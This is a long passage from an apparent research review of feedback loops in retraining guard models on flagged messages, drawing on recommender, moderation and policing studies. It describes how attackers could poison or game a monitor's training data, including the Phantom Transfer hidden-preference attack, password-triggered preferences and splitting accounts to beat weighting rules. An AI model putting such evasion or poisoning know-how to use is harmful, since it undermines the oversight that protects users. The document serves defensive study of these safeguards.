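Each simulation ran for 5,000 steps and showed the user five of 100 items at each step. The speed at which the user's interests drifted was averaged over 30 runs. Some items had a negative δ, meaning that a click made the user less interested in them. Every recommender except a random one soon concentrated on the five items with the strongest positive reinforcement. Interests also drifted under the random recommender, but much more slowly.

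The outcome depends on the assumption that interest reinforces itself. In a simpler version of the model, each time an item is shown, the user's interest in it changes from μ to (1 + k)μ + b. With k = 0.1 and b = 0.05, an interest of 1 becomes 1.15, then about 1.32, and keeps growing. With k = −0.1 and the same b, it becomes 0.95, then about 0.91, and settles at 0.5 no matter how often the item appears. Whether repetition makes people more interested or bores them is an empirical question, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interests directly.

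### Simulations with real schedules and purchases

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates two years of monthly retraining on records from Amazon and the music site Last.fm. It varies the adoption rate, which is the probability that a user picks from the recommended list rather than choosing independently. It measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all sales. On the Amazon data, the most concentrating algorithm raised the coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. The changes on Last.fm were much smaller.

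Each user consumed a narrower range of items over time at every adoption rate, including zero, when nobody followed a recommendation. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop, but their model of independent choice could produce the narrowing without any recommender, because it draws 40% of a user's options from that user's own history and another 40% from generally popular items. The same researchers had concluded in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) that the loop makes individual consumption more diverse. They now say that this appears only when one compares adoption rates at the end of a simulation instead of following users through time.

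*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of retraining. The study used phone location data to simulate restaurant visits by 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of four US metropolitan areas. One recommender was retrained every week for about three years, while an otherwise identical one was trained only once. With retraining, at least a fifth of venues stopped receiving simulated visits under every algorithm, and retraining caused more than half of that loss. The most accurate algorithm also left people 15–21% more segregated by income than in the real data.

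A venue that lost its simulated visitors would not necessarily close. Venues outnumbered simulated residents, so many probably had few simulated visits to begin with. The recommender also learned only from the last four months of visits, so a restaurant that nobody had visited in that time could not return to its lists, whereas a real restaurant could advertise or offer a discount to attract customers.

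### Experiments on real customers

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analysed a two-week experiment on the Canadian website of a large retailer, with 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products. Some visitors saw a panel of products that similar customers had viewed, some saw products that similar customers had bought, and the control group saw neither.

Both recommendation panels concentrated sales. With recommendations based on purchases, the share of the best-selling product subcategory rose from 2.2% to 5.6%, and that of the top five from 10.0% to 14.5%. But individual customers did not clearly buy a narrower range. They explored new kinds of products, and similar customers explored the same ones. Sales of niche products rose, and they lost market share only because sales of popular products rose more. An earlier model and simulation in *Blockbuster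 Culture's Next Rise or Fall* had predicted much the same pattern, so simulations can correctly predict the direction of such effects.

An experiment on Spotify had the opposite result. Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* reports that personalised podcast recommendations made each listener's choices less diverse but spread listening across more podcasts overall. The control groups explain at least part of the difference. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw the most popular podcasts among people of similar age and background. Personalisation spreads listening more widely than showing people the same hits.

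Neither experiment isolates the effect of retraining. The retailer's system retrained every three days, but about 77% of visitors were in the control group and still contributed to the site's purchase and viewing data, which would have weakened any feedback loop. Measuring the loop would require giving two groups separate recommenders, retraining one on its own users' behaviour and leaving the other unchanged.

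Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, come closer to observing a feedback loop in a deployed system. For about a week in 2022, a Chinese short-video platform encouraged users to go to bed by promoting videos in which celebrities told them it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system raised these videos' scores for each user until that user had received one. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

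Night-time use in the treatment group rose by 14.75% and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Total use rose by 2.18%. The mix of recommended videos also changed. In the weeks after the campaign, for example, games made up 3.92% of the control group's recommendations and about 4.07% of the treatment group's. Luo and colleagues argue that the reminders revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had missed, and that it then updated its estimate of these users' preferences.

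Random assignment provides strong evidence that the campaign increased use. The claim that the recommender learned from it is an inference, because the researchers observed the feeds but not the model's updates. People who stayed up later during the campaign may have formed new viewing habits, which would also change their recommendations. Freezing the recommender for half of the treatment group would have helped separate the two explanations.

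### Audits with automated accounts

Outside researchers cannot assign a platform's users to experimental groups, so they often create automated accounts (bots) and record what the platform recommends. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) based their bots on the viewing histories of 125 real people, many of them heavy viewers of far-right videos. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a person's history. One then watched the next 60 videos that person had chosen, while the others picked from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules.

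The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan on average, and the difference was largest for the most partisan users. In a second test, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pulling people towards extremes at that time. It is weaker evidence about the long-term loop. The real users had made their choices on a site that was already recommending videos to them, so the "preferences" that the bots copied may partly reflect earlier recommendations. The histories also date from 2021 and 2022, after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

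Short-term experiments with human viewers have produced similar results. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments with just under 9,000 people on a YouTube-like site. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes, though the researchers could not rule out effects from long exposure or on small vulnerable groups.

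Audits can also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier results were hard to reproduce and held only for a short time. It also warns that bots often behave unlike real users. An outside audit of a guard model that changes every week would go out of date in the same way.

### Why measured effects are often smaller

The Gini coefficient rose by 0.24 in the most extreme Amazon simulation, but by less than 0.1 for purchases in the retailer's experiment. The figures are not directly comparable because the simulation covered two years and its users followed every recommendation. Those differences probably explain much of the gap.

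Real people also search, ask friends and arrive knowing what they want. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon customer who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Recommenders account for 10–30% of a site's activity in simple counts of such clicks, which probably overstate their effect. Simulations have a similar flaw if they treat every accepted recommendation as a changed choice.

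The number of retraining rounds also matters. The retailer's system could retrain about four times in two weeks, compared with 20 rounds for Mansoury and colleagues, 90 for Chaney and colleagues and more than 150 for Weng and colleagues. A small effect in a short experiment is therefore weak evidence that a feedback loop's effect will stay small. It may not, since in the case of the sleep reminders, at most one promoted video per person was followed by weeks of extra use.

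### Exploration, weighting and what they cost

The simplest way to learn about items that a recommender rarely shows is to show some of them. *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the field, explains that bandit algorithms break the feedback loop by adding a controlled amount of randomness. They balance showing items that already do well with trying items they have little data on.

In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, exploration helped most when new items kept arriving. An algorithm that always tried unseen items first stopped the drift in interests even when the catalogue grew at a slowing rate. Another bandit algorithm needed five new items at every step to stop it. A recommender that was given the user's exact interests and never explored failed to stop the drift at any growth rate. Adding a little noise to this recommender sped up the drift, because the noise led it to items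 that reinforced the user's interest faster. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) tested exploration for three months on one of the largest short-video platforms. New and rarely watched videos reached more people, and the resulting change in the catalogue improved users' long-term experience. But exploration loses clicks straight away. If a random video gets half as many clicks as a chosen one, giving random videos 5% of the places loses 2.5% of clicks. Exploration also leaves the system's goal unchanged. The sleep reminders worked as accidental exploration, and if Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender used what it learned to keep people watching.

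Engineers can also correct existing data with inverse probability weighting, which *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) applies to ratings. A rating that had a 1% chance of appearing in the data gets a weight of 100.

Weighted estimates are noisy when few opinions are observed. Suppose 1,000 people could rate a film and half of them would like it. If each opinion has a 50% chance of being observed, the estimated share who like it has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the chance is 1%, the estimate rests on about ten people and the standard error is about 16 points. Weighting gives those ten people more influence but doesn't replace the missing opinions.

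*Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) reduces the noise by capping the weights. With a cap of 20, a rating that should count as 100 counts as only 20, so some of the original bias returns. The probabilities also have to be right. If engineers think the 1% chance was 2%, they give the film half the weight it needs. Weighting cannot help with items that the recommender never shows, just as it cannot help with inputs that a monitor never flags.

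Chaney and colleagues briefly tried weighting in their repeated-training simulation. It made users' choices more valuable and less alike, but they left a full study for later. Weng and colleagues left the algorithm unchanged and moved less popular restaurants up its lists. This more than halved the number of venues that lost all simulated visits, and it reduced income segregation under three of the four algorithms. It also made the recommender somewhat worse at predicting where people had actually gone, which is the measure platforms normally use to choose an algorithm.

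### How far clicks resemble flags

A recommender and a monitor both influence which examples their next versions learn from, but a monitor receives every message, including those it doesn't flag. Staff at the toll company can read an unflagged message later and decide whether it was an attack, whereas a music service can't tell from its logs whether a listener would have liked a song she never heard. Exploration therefore burdens a monitor's users less, because checking extra messages takes staff time but doesn't make anyone's service worse.

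Sampling yields less useful data for a monitor than for a recommender because missed attacks are rare. A user of the Chinese video platform receives about 400 videos a day, so exploring with 1% of them yields four reactions per user a day. A random audit of 1% of the toll company's unflagged messages would find a missed attack only about once every 20 days.

Recommenders usually learn from clicks that nobody has checked, whereas people often review a monitor's flags before training. The comparison with recommenders is much closer under self-training, where nobody reviews the flags.

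The simulations are least useful for predicting what attackers will do. The simulated users accept whatever ranks highly, so popular items become more popular. But an attacker whose jailbreak gets flagged has a reason to abandon it, so the guard's training data may fill up with jailbreaks that people no longer use. None of the three classic simulations includes users who choose their clicks to mislead the next version of the recommender.

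An assistant trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings resembles a recommender more than a guard does. Users can rate only the answers they receive, most users are probably honest, and a popular assistant receives too many ratings for staff to check each one. If users keep rewarding one style of answer, the assistant may stop producing the alternatives, and the company then collects no ratings to show whether users would have preferred them.

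## Content moderation and policing: what happens when only flagged cases are checked

Content moderation resembles the work of a guard model more closely than recommendation does. A moderation classifier decides whether a message breaks a rule, reviewers check some of its decisions, and the company trains the next version on the reviewers' labels. Reviewers can't check every message, so the company has to choose which ones they see.

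### How OpenAI chose which messages to label

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service. The classifier gives each message eight scores, for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment and the most severe forms of the first three.

Some of these harms are very rare. In a sample of users' prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Someone reading prompts at random would expect to find one hateful threat in about 5,900 prompts.

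OpenAI draws a large random sample from its traffic, masks personal information and scores every message with the latest classifier. Three methods then select messages for people to label. The first picks at random, so that part of the training data matches the real traffic. The second picks at random among messages that score above a threshold for some category, which amounts to training on flags. The third takes the messages with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.

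OpenAI then adjusts the selection using metadata, giving each group of messages a weight proportional to the square root of its size. If the groups were customer accounts, one with 10,000 messages would count only ten times as much as one with 100. The rule is meant to increase variety, but it would also limit the influence of an attacker who sent 10,000 messages from a single account. The attacker would get ten times as much weight by sending 100 messages from each of 100 accounts.

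Markov and colleagues compared this mixture with purely random sampling. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they added about 2,000 messages from a pool of 500,000.

| Content | Share of randomly chosen messages | Share of messages chosen by OpenAI's mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | About 40% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% |
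| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% |

Over three rounds, the mixture would have found about 40 examples of threatening hate, compared with about two for random sampling. The classifier trained on the mixture also improved more in every category. But the experiment did not include a version trained only on high-scoring messages, so it cannot show how much the random part contributed.

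The improvement on the rarest harms is also hard to measure. The test set held about 5,500 messages from OpenAI's traffic. If OpenAI drew them at random, only about two would have contained threatening hate. If it instead used a classifier to pick messages likely to be harmful, the test could have missed the same cases the classifier missed.

Training on real traffic improved the classifier. One version was trained on about 159,000 public and synthetic examples. Adding 60,000 labelled messages from OpenAI's own service raised its score for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.621, where 1 means finding every case without a false positive.

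OpenAI checks its human labellers by having auditors reread, for each category, ten messages that the labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. This is more informative than rereading random messages, because nearly all of those are harmless and everyone agrees about them. But the check misses any harmful message that both the labeller and the classifier passed.

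### Current practice at Meta

Companies say less about how they train their current classifiers. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes classifiers that block or flag the inputs and outputs of its AI products. Meta says it keeps improving them but does not say whether it trains them on the prompts they flag.

The report includes a month of results from a classifier that flags requests for help with cyberattacks. Nearly 92% of the flagged prompts involved developing exploits, while only 1% involved ways to evade detection. Meta infers that few of these users have reached the stage of deploying an attack.

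The classifier might instead be better at recognising requests for exploits than requests about evasion. Suppose users send 1,000 exploit requests and 200 evasion requests, and the classifier catches 92% of the exploit requests and 5% of the evasion requests. Evasion would then make up about 1% of the flags but 17% of the requests. Meta acknowledges that its results depend on where and how it looks. Labelling some unflagged prompts would help it decide between the two explanations.

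Etienne and Çelebi (2023), in *Listen to What They Say*, describe a feedback loop in Facebook's work on false news. Fact-checkers' ratings trained the algorithms that chose posts for them to check, and they reviewed only posts that had reached a certain level of attention. If the algorithms overlooked a new style of hoax, the fact-checkers were less likely to supply the ratings needed to correct the algorithms.

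### False reports from users

Users can also influence which posts a platform checks. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) explains that flagging is the only way ordinary users can directly ask a platform to act against a post for everyone. Staff and automated tools review the flagged posts and may remove them or ban the people who wrote them. Some groups exploit this by reporting opponents who have broken no rule.

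Meta has repeatedly removed networks that mass-reported other users. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes one in Vietnam that filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against critics of the government. *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022) describes about 2,800 accounts, Groups and Pages in Indonesia that falsely reported people, mostly in the Wahhabi Muslim community. Some members created fake accounts in a real person's name and used them to report that person for impersonation. *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (JURIST, 2023) describes a network linked to the Bolivian government that combined fake accounts with mass reports against the opposition.

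One person may be able to send many reports alone. In *Inside TikTok's mass reporting problem*, the Los Angeles Times (2021) interviewed someone who said he was 14 and had written a program that automatically sends TikTok many reports.

In all these cases the known aim was to get posts or people removed. None of the sources shows that false reports entered a classifier's training data, though they could if a moderator upheld a false report and the platform later trained on that decision. Nimmo and colleagues describe a different kind of training, in which Meta feeds the tactics of abusive networks into its automated detection.

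Mass reporting depends on posts being public. A chatbot conversation is normally private, so a user's opponents can't see it to report it. They can still submit false feedback on their own conversations, as the spammers did with the emails they sent to Gmail.

To measure how often ordinary reports are wrong, Etienne and Çelebi examined 8,975 items that people in France, Britain and the United States had reported as false news on Facebook or Instagram in June 2020. Fact-checkers had confirmed only 7% as false. Another 35% made some claim that a reasonable person might question, and about 20% had a different problem, such as spam or nudity. The researchers judged 34% to be probably irrelevant, including opinions and pictures of happy couples.

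So most of the mistaken reports did not look malicious. But the researchers gave people the benefit of the doubt, and they chose a varied sample with few repeated posts or reporters, which makes it unsuitable for estimating how common coordinated reporting is.

In the full data, American Instagram users made about 83 million of the reports, an average of roughly 500 per item. A widely shared hoax or a mass-reporting campaign could produce that many. The number of reports helped to distinguish questionable claims from irrelevant posts on Instagram, but a mass-reporting network can fake this signal.

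A strict limit on each person's reports would also discard some good ones. One Instagram user made 1,175 reports about 37 items. Ten of these items were in the sample, and fact-checkers had confirmed eight of them as false news.

### When the classifier changes and the text does not

Retraining can change a classifier's results without its users knowing. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores how toxic a comment is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

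Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used Perspective to rescore a public collection of about 100,000 prompts that it had originally scored before September 2020. By February 2023, the number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way.

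The researchers also rescored stored answers from 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for only about six months. The main toxicity score changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd, with lower ranks meaning more toxic answers, although its answers were the same.

Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained changes this large. Jigsaw had warned users that scores might change and that it could not notify them of every update. The later version may well have been more accurate, but the researchers did not compare both sets of scores with new human labels. They also had no access to Jigsaw's retraining data, so the drift cannot be attributed to flagged comments.

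An AI company that tracks abuse by counting flags also has to distinguish changes like these from real changes in its users, such as the one in the DriftGuard study. For benchmarks, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever someone adds a model. A company could similarly rescore a fixed set of old messages after every update to its guard.

Outside customers need to know which version of a moderation model they are using. Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI's current moderation service because customers reach it through a name that always points to the latest model. If a toll company relied on the service, its chatbot could start blocking different messages even though the company had changed nothing.

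### Bias in the labels

Perspective also made more mistakes about some groups than others. Jigsaw's own early tests found that it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it flagged African-American English too often and missed hate directed at marginalised groups. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Outsiders could measure these differences but not trace their cause, because Jigsaw published too little about who labelled the training comments and how.

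Retraining on flags can carry such differences forward even if people review every flag. Suppose two groups of customers each send 10,000 harmless messages, and the guard flags 2% of the first group's and 1% of the second's. If reviewers wrongly uphold 10% of the flags in both groups, the next training set gains 20 false examples of abuse from the first group and 10 from the second. If reviewers find the first group's dialect harder to understand and wrongly uphold 20% of its flags, it contributes 40 false examples, four times as many as the second group, although it had only twice as many flags.

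OpenAI's engineers found a related problem in their moderation data. The phrase "all immigrants" appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, and the classifier sometimes rated the phrase by itself as hateful. It also rated "black women" as hateful.

The researchers added 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data, many of which applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object such as a black blanket. The classifier's score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bias became smaller but did not disappear. Retraining can therefore reduce a bias that engineers have noticed and can write examples for. None of these studies measured a group bias over successive rounds of retraining on flagged messages, so the claim that such a bias would grow is still an inference.

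Bias is harder to notice when the same classifier selects the training data and grades the result. Some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text before training a language model, and researchers used it to measure how toxic language models were. If the filter wrongly removes harmless African-American English, the model learns less of that dialect, and grading with the same bias will miss this fault. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this amplifies errors, but did not measure by how much. A company that uses its current guard both to label training data and to test the next guard runs the same risk.

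### Drug arrests in Oakland

Predictive policing is the clearest case of people checking only where a model predicts they will find something, because police can only discover crimes in places they visit. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) studied PredPol, a program that forecasts crime from the type, place and time of recorded crimes. The study applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California.

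Drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere in the city. Estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. The algorithm would mostly have sent police back to the areas with many recorded crimes. Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, despite similar estimated drug use.

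Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

Critics objected that the survey estimates were based on where drug users live, although people may use drugs away from home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. It adds that the simulated feedback loop does not depend on the map of drug use being right. However, the loop occurs only if officers find more crime where they are sent, and the 20% figure was assumed, not measured.

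Ensign and colleagues used the same Oakland data to test their urn model, in which crimes found on past patrols determine where an officer goes next. They compared the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When the model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent every patrol there. Adding residents' reports with equal weight reduced the error but did not remove it.

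One correction discards a larger share of the incidents police find in places they visit often. It brought the split of patrols between places close to the right one, but at that split it discards about half of all the incidents found. Inverse probability weighting would avoid this loss.

The researchers also simulated a year of using PredPol, with daily retraining on the previous 180 days of data. The forecasts varied wildly between runs without the correction, but with it they still fluctuated only around the right split. The correction can be used without access to the program's internal workings, because it only filters the incoming records. But it assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in one area, the extra arrests will still distort the forecasts.

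### The Los Angeles trials

Field trials have not found the racial bias in arrests that the Oakland simulation might suggest. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested crime forecasting in three divisions of the Los Angeles police and two in Kent, England. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests from the Los Angeles experiments and found no significant difference in the proportion of arrests by racial or ethnic group.

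The Markup (2021) notes that PredPol's founders did this research and compared the software with human analysts. The result is good evidence that the software did not make arrests much more unequal than existing practice, but it cannot show that either method was fair, because analysts often rely on the same police records.

The Los Angeles result and the Oakland simulation can both be right because they concern different crimes. PredPol told Mic that it does not forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Police usually learn of a car theft from the owner, whether or not an officer was nearby. The feedback loop should be weaker when more of the records come from victims, as Ensign and colleagues' model also predicts. The arrest comparison did not test whether forecasts become more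 skewed over many rounds of retraining.

### Watching flagged accounts more closely

A chatbot's monitor scores every message, but the patrol problem can still arise if a company gives extra attention to accounts it has already flagged. Doing so is natural, and Meta says it may act against people who persistently try to misuse its models.

Suppose the toll company's staff read every conversation from previously flagged accounts but only 1% of conversations from other accounts. If abuse is equally common in both groups, they will find 100 times as much per account in the flagged group. A new guard that uses an account's history as evidence could then learn to treat previously flagged customers as far more dangerous, including the worried driver whose question the first guard flagged by mistake.

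Ensign and colleagues' correction suits this case well, because the company knows how often it reads each group's conversations. It could weight each find from the other accounts 100 times as heavily, or keep only 1% of the finds from the flagged accounts.

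## Tests of safeguards for the retraining loop

Reweighting corrects for how often staff look at each group of accounts but does nothing about a poisoned message already in the training set. Companies can add safeguards when a flag arrives, during training and before release. Researchers have measured how well some of these safeguards work, but for others the only public evidence is a company's description of its own practice.

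### Confirming flags before training on them

A company can require a person's approval before flags change its guard. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule at Uber. Uber's guard is a language model that compares messages with lists of what each customer-facing AI agent should and shouldn't handle. Engineers improve it mainly by editing the lists rather than retraining the model, but the risk is similar because ideas for the edits come from live messages.

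At Uber, a new attack or a confirmed mistake can start an investigation but can never change the active lists automatically. A stronger model judges sampled conversations without access to the guard's verdict. An independent check then settles the cases where the two models disagree and reviews a sample of those where they agree, since both can make the same mistake. People review every new version before it goes live.

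Pal and colleagues don't measure how much the human review helps. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) measured the effect of human review on a malware detector. They retrained the detector every week, using 1.1 million files submitted to VirusTotal over two and a half years. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, it caught 72% of malicious files without any reviews, 77% with 10 reviews a day and 89% with 80. About 1,200 files arrived per day, so 80 reviews covered less than 7% of them. The detector still caught 82% when the reviewers missed a tenth of the malicious files and labeled 5% of the harmless ones as malicious.

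That study simulated its reviewers, using antivirus results from at least eight months later as their verdicts. The reviewers saw only files that the scanners had passed and the detector had not confidently classified as malicious. The results are therefore better evidence for having reviewers check possible misses than for having them confirm flags.

Having people confirm flags should stop attacks that exploit automatic labels. David Miller and colleagues describe an early example, in which attackers sent legitimate-looking emails from a blacklisted address. The spam filter labeled the emails as spam because of the address, then learned to associate their text with spam. A human reader could have corrected the labels. Human confirmation would not stop the prankster, whose jailbreaks are already labeled correctly.

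The time needed for review depends on the number of flags. At a minute per message, the toll company's staff could read all 115 daily flags in under two hours. A company with a million flags a day would have to review a sample.

### Limiting what one attacker can contribute

A limit of five messages per account would cut the prankster's share of the day's flagged messages from 30% to 4%, but only if the prankster had a single account. Bursztein warns that limits on accounts and internet addresses encourage attackers to buy more of both from a busy black market.

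Some campaigns don't need fake accounts. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. A limit per person does little against thousands of people. Bursztein advises checking whether feedback is authentic and combining it with other signals before acting on it.

Limiting how many examples are accepted from each campaign is harder to evade than limiting how many are accepted from each account. Uber removes duplicates, records where examples came from and limits how many each source can supply. The toll company could similarly group messages with related wording and topics, then accept only five from each group. An attacker would then have to make the messages look unrelated, which might also weaken their effect on the retrained guard.

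The same limit would discard many examples from a real wave of attacks. This may not matter much if the company uses proliferation, since Peng and colleagues' guard learned to block a type of jailbreak from a single example. Neither Bursztein nor Pal and colleagues report how much a limit reduces the damage from poisoning.

### Auditing messages that raised no flag

Pinterest audits a model that looks for low-quality posts among those that simpler models could not classify. In *PinSieve*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that reviewers see the posts scoring above a threshold by default, while the rest pass automatically. Staff label a sample of the passed posts. The system records how likely each one was to be sampled, so that engineers can weight the results correctly.

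The toll company could do the same by reading 20% of the messages that score just below the guard's threshold and 1% of the other unflagged ones. Suppose it finds ten missed attacks near the threshold and one elsewhere in a month. Each of the ten represents five attacks and the other one represents 100, so the company would estimate 150 missed attacks. If the guard caught 450 that month, its false negative rate is about 25%. Without the weights, the company would count only 11 missed attacks and estimate a rate of about 2%.

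The estimate depends heavily on that one distant attack. Without it in the sample, the estimated rate would have been 10%. Staff also have a lot to read: about 3,900 messages in total if 5,000 a month score just below the threshold.

Pinterest's model passes 42% of these posts automatically, compared with 20% for its predecessor. Its estimated miss rate, which depends on the audits, is 13.2%, slightly lower than its predecessor's.

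Gao and colleagues also used six months of past records to test two ways of choosing data for monthly retraining. One drew a representative random sample. The other mixed representative posts, recent posts and posts the model was uncertain about, and the system adjusted the mixture if it differed too much from normal traffic. When the model passed the lowest-scoring half of posts, it missed an average of 17.7% of low-quality posts with the random sample and 13.3% with the mixture. Both methods could draw on audited posts, so the comparison does not show how either would perform without audits.

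*Lattice* (2026) describes a less labour-intensive substitute for an audit, in which a general-purpose guard checks each new conversation alongside the specialised guards and marks any threat that only it detects. This could cover far more traffic than people can read, but it misses threats that none of the guards can detect.

### Filtering out suspicious examples

Engineers can also try to filter out poisoned examples before training. This has stopped some crude attacks, such as the emails full of dictionary words that Nelson and colleagues sent to a spam filter. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues tested an attack that is much harder to spot.

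Researchers told one language model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then deleted every answer in which a word search or another model detected the subject. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the model replied, "A software intermediary." Models trained on these answers still tended to name the chosen subject as a favourite. On Qwen3-14B, the attack succeeded in 96% of tests when the subject was Ronald Reagan, but in only 12% when it was Catholicism.

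None of 11 defences applied to the data consistently stopped the attack. One used a judge model that was told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. Another had a different model paraphrase every answer. Draganov and colleagues recommend also keeping records of where data came from and testing the trained model for unwanted preferences. Such tests sometimes detected the attack, but did worse when the preference appeared only after a password.

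An ordinary chatbot user could not easily carry out this attack, because it requires control over the answers in the training data. In most of the experiments, the attacker supplied all of those answers. The attack also succeeded less often as the share of clean data rose, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. It could more plausibly enter a retraining loop through the model that writes extra training examples, so a company that uses an outside model for this step would have reason to check that model as well as the flagged messages.

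### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Voting among models can limit the damage from poisoned training examples that nobody has found. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into slices, train one model on each and use the answer that gets the most votes. Because a fixed rule assigns each example to a slice by its content alone, adding one example changes only one slice and at most one vote.

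Suppose the toll company trains 100 guards, and 70 of them judge a customer's message harmless. An attacker who wants the company to block it has to turn enough of those votes:

| Poisoned examples, each in a different slice | Votes for "harmless" | Votes for "harmful" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | Allowed |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | Allowed |
| 19 | 51 | 49 | Allowed |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | Tie |
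| 21 | 49 | 51 | Blocked |

Nineteen poisoned examples cannot change the result of the vote, whatever they contain. In general, if the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result is safe against up to (a − b − 1)/2 added examples, rounded down. A rule that breaks ties in the winner's favour can raise this number by one.

The drawback is that each model sees less data. With 60,000 handwritten digits split into 1,200 slices, accuracy was 96%, and at least half of the test images were guaranteed safe against 448 added or removed examples. The small photos of CIFAR-10 were much harder. With 50 slices, accuracy was 70% and the same guarantee covered nine examples. With 250 slices, accuracy fell to 56% and the guarantee to five examples, because the models were too weak to agree by a wide margin.

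In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended voting to language models. They split 50,000 examples into 500 slices and trained a model on each to choose which software tool an agent should use. For the median request, an attacker would need at least 249 poisoned examples to change the choice. The models together chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. But running all 500 on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel could remove most of the delay but would require much more hardware.

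Another test used 20 slices against a real attack that altered 10% of the training data. For one target, the car company Tesla, the attack's success rate fell from 49% to 6%. The formal guarantee cannot explain this drop, because with 20 votes it covers only nine or ten poisoned examples, and nearly every slice would have contained some poison. Each model was trained on far fewer poisoned examples than a model trained on all the data, which may be why the attack weakened.

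Proliferation could undermine the guarantee. If a language model turns one poisoned jailbreak into 20 variants, they could end up in 20 different slices and change 20 votes. The company could prevent this by keeping all variants of a message in the same slice as the original. It would also have to start every guard from a trustworthy model, because poison in a shared starting model affects all the votes.

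### Retraining from a clean base

According to Ming and colleagues, Sangfor starts every retraining round from the original base model, so a bad round has no lasting effect on the model once the company goes back to the previous version.

That works best if staff notice the problem quickly. Since the current guard helps select the training data, a bad one that stays in use for three rounds influences the data for all three. Removing the original poisoned batch would not undo those selections, so the company would have to select the later examples again with a guard it trusts.

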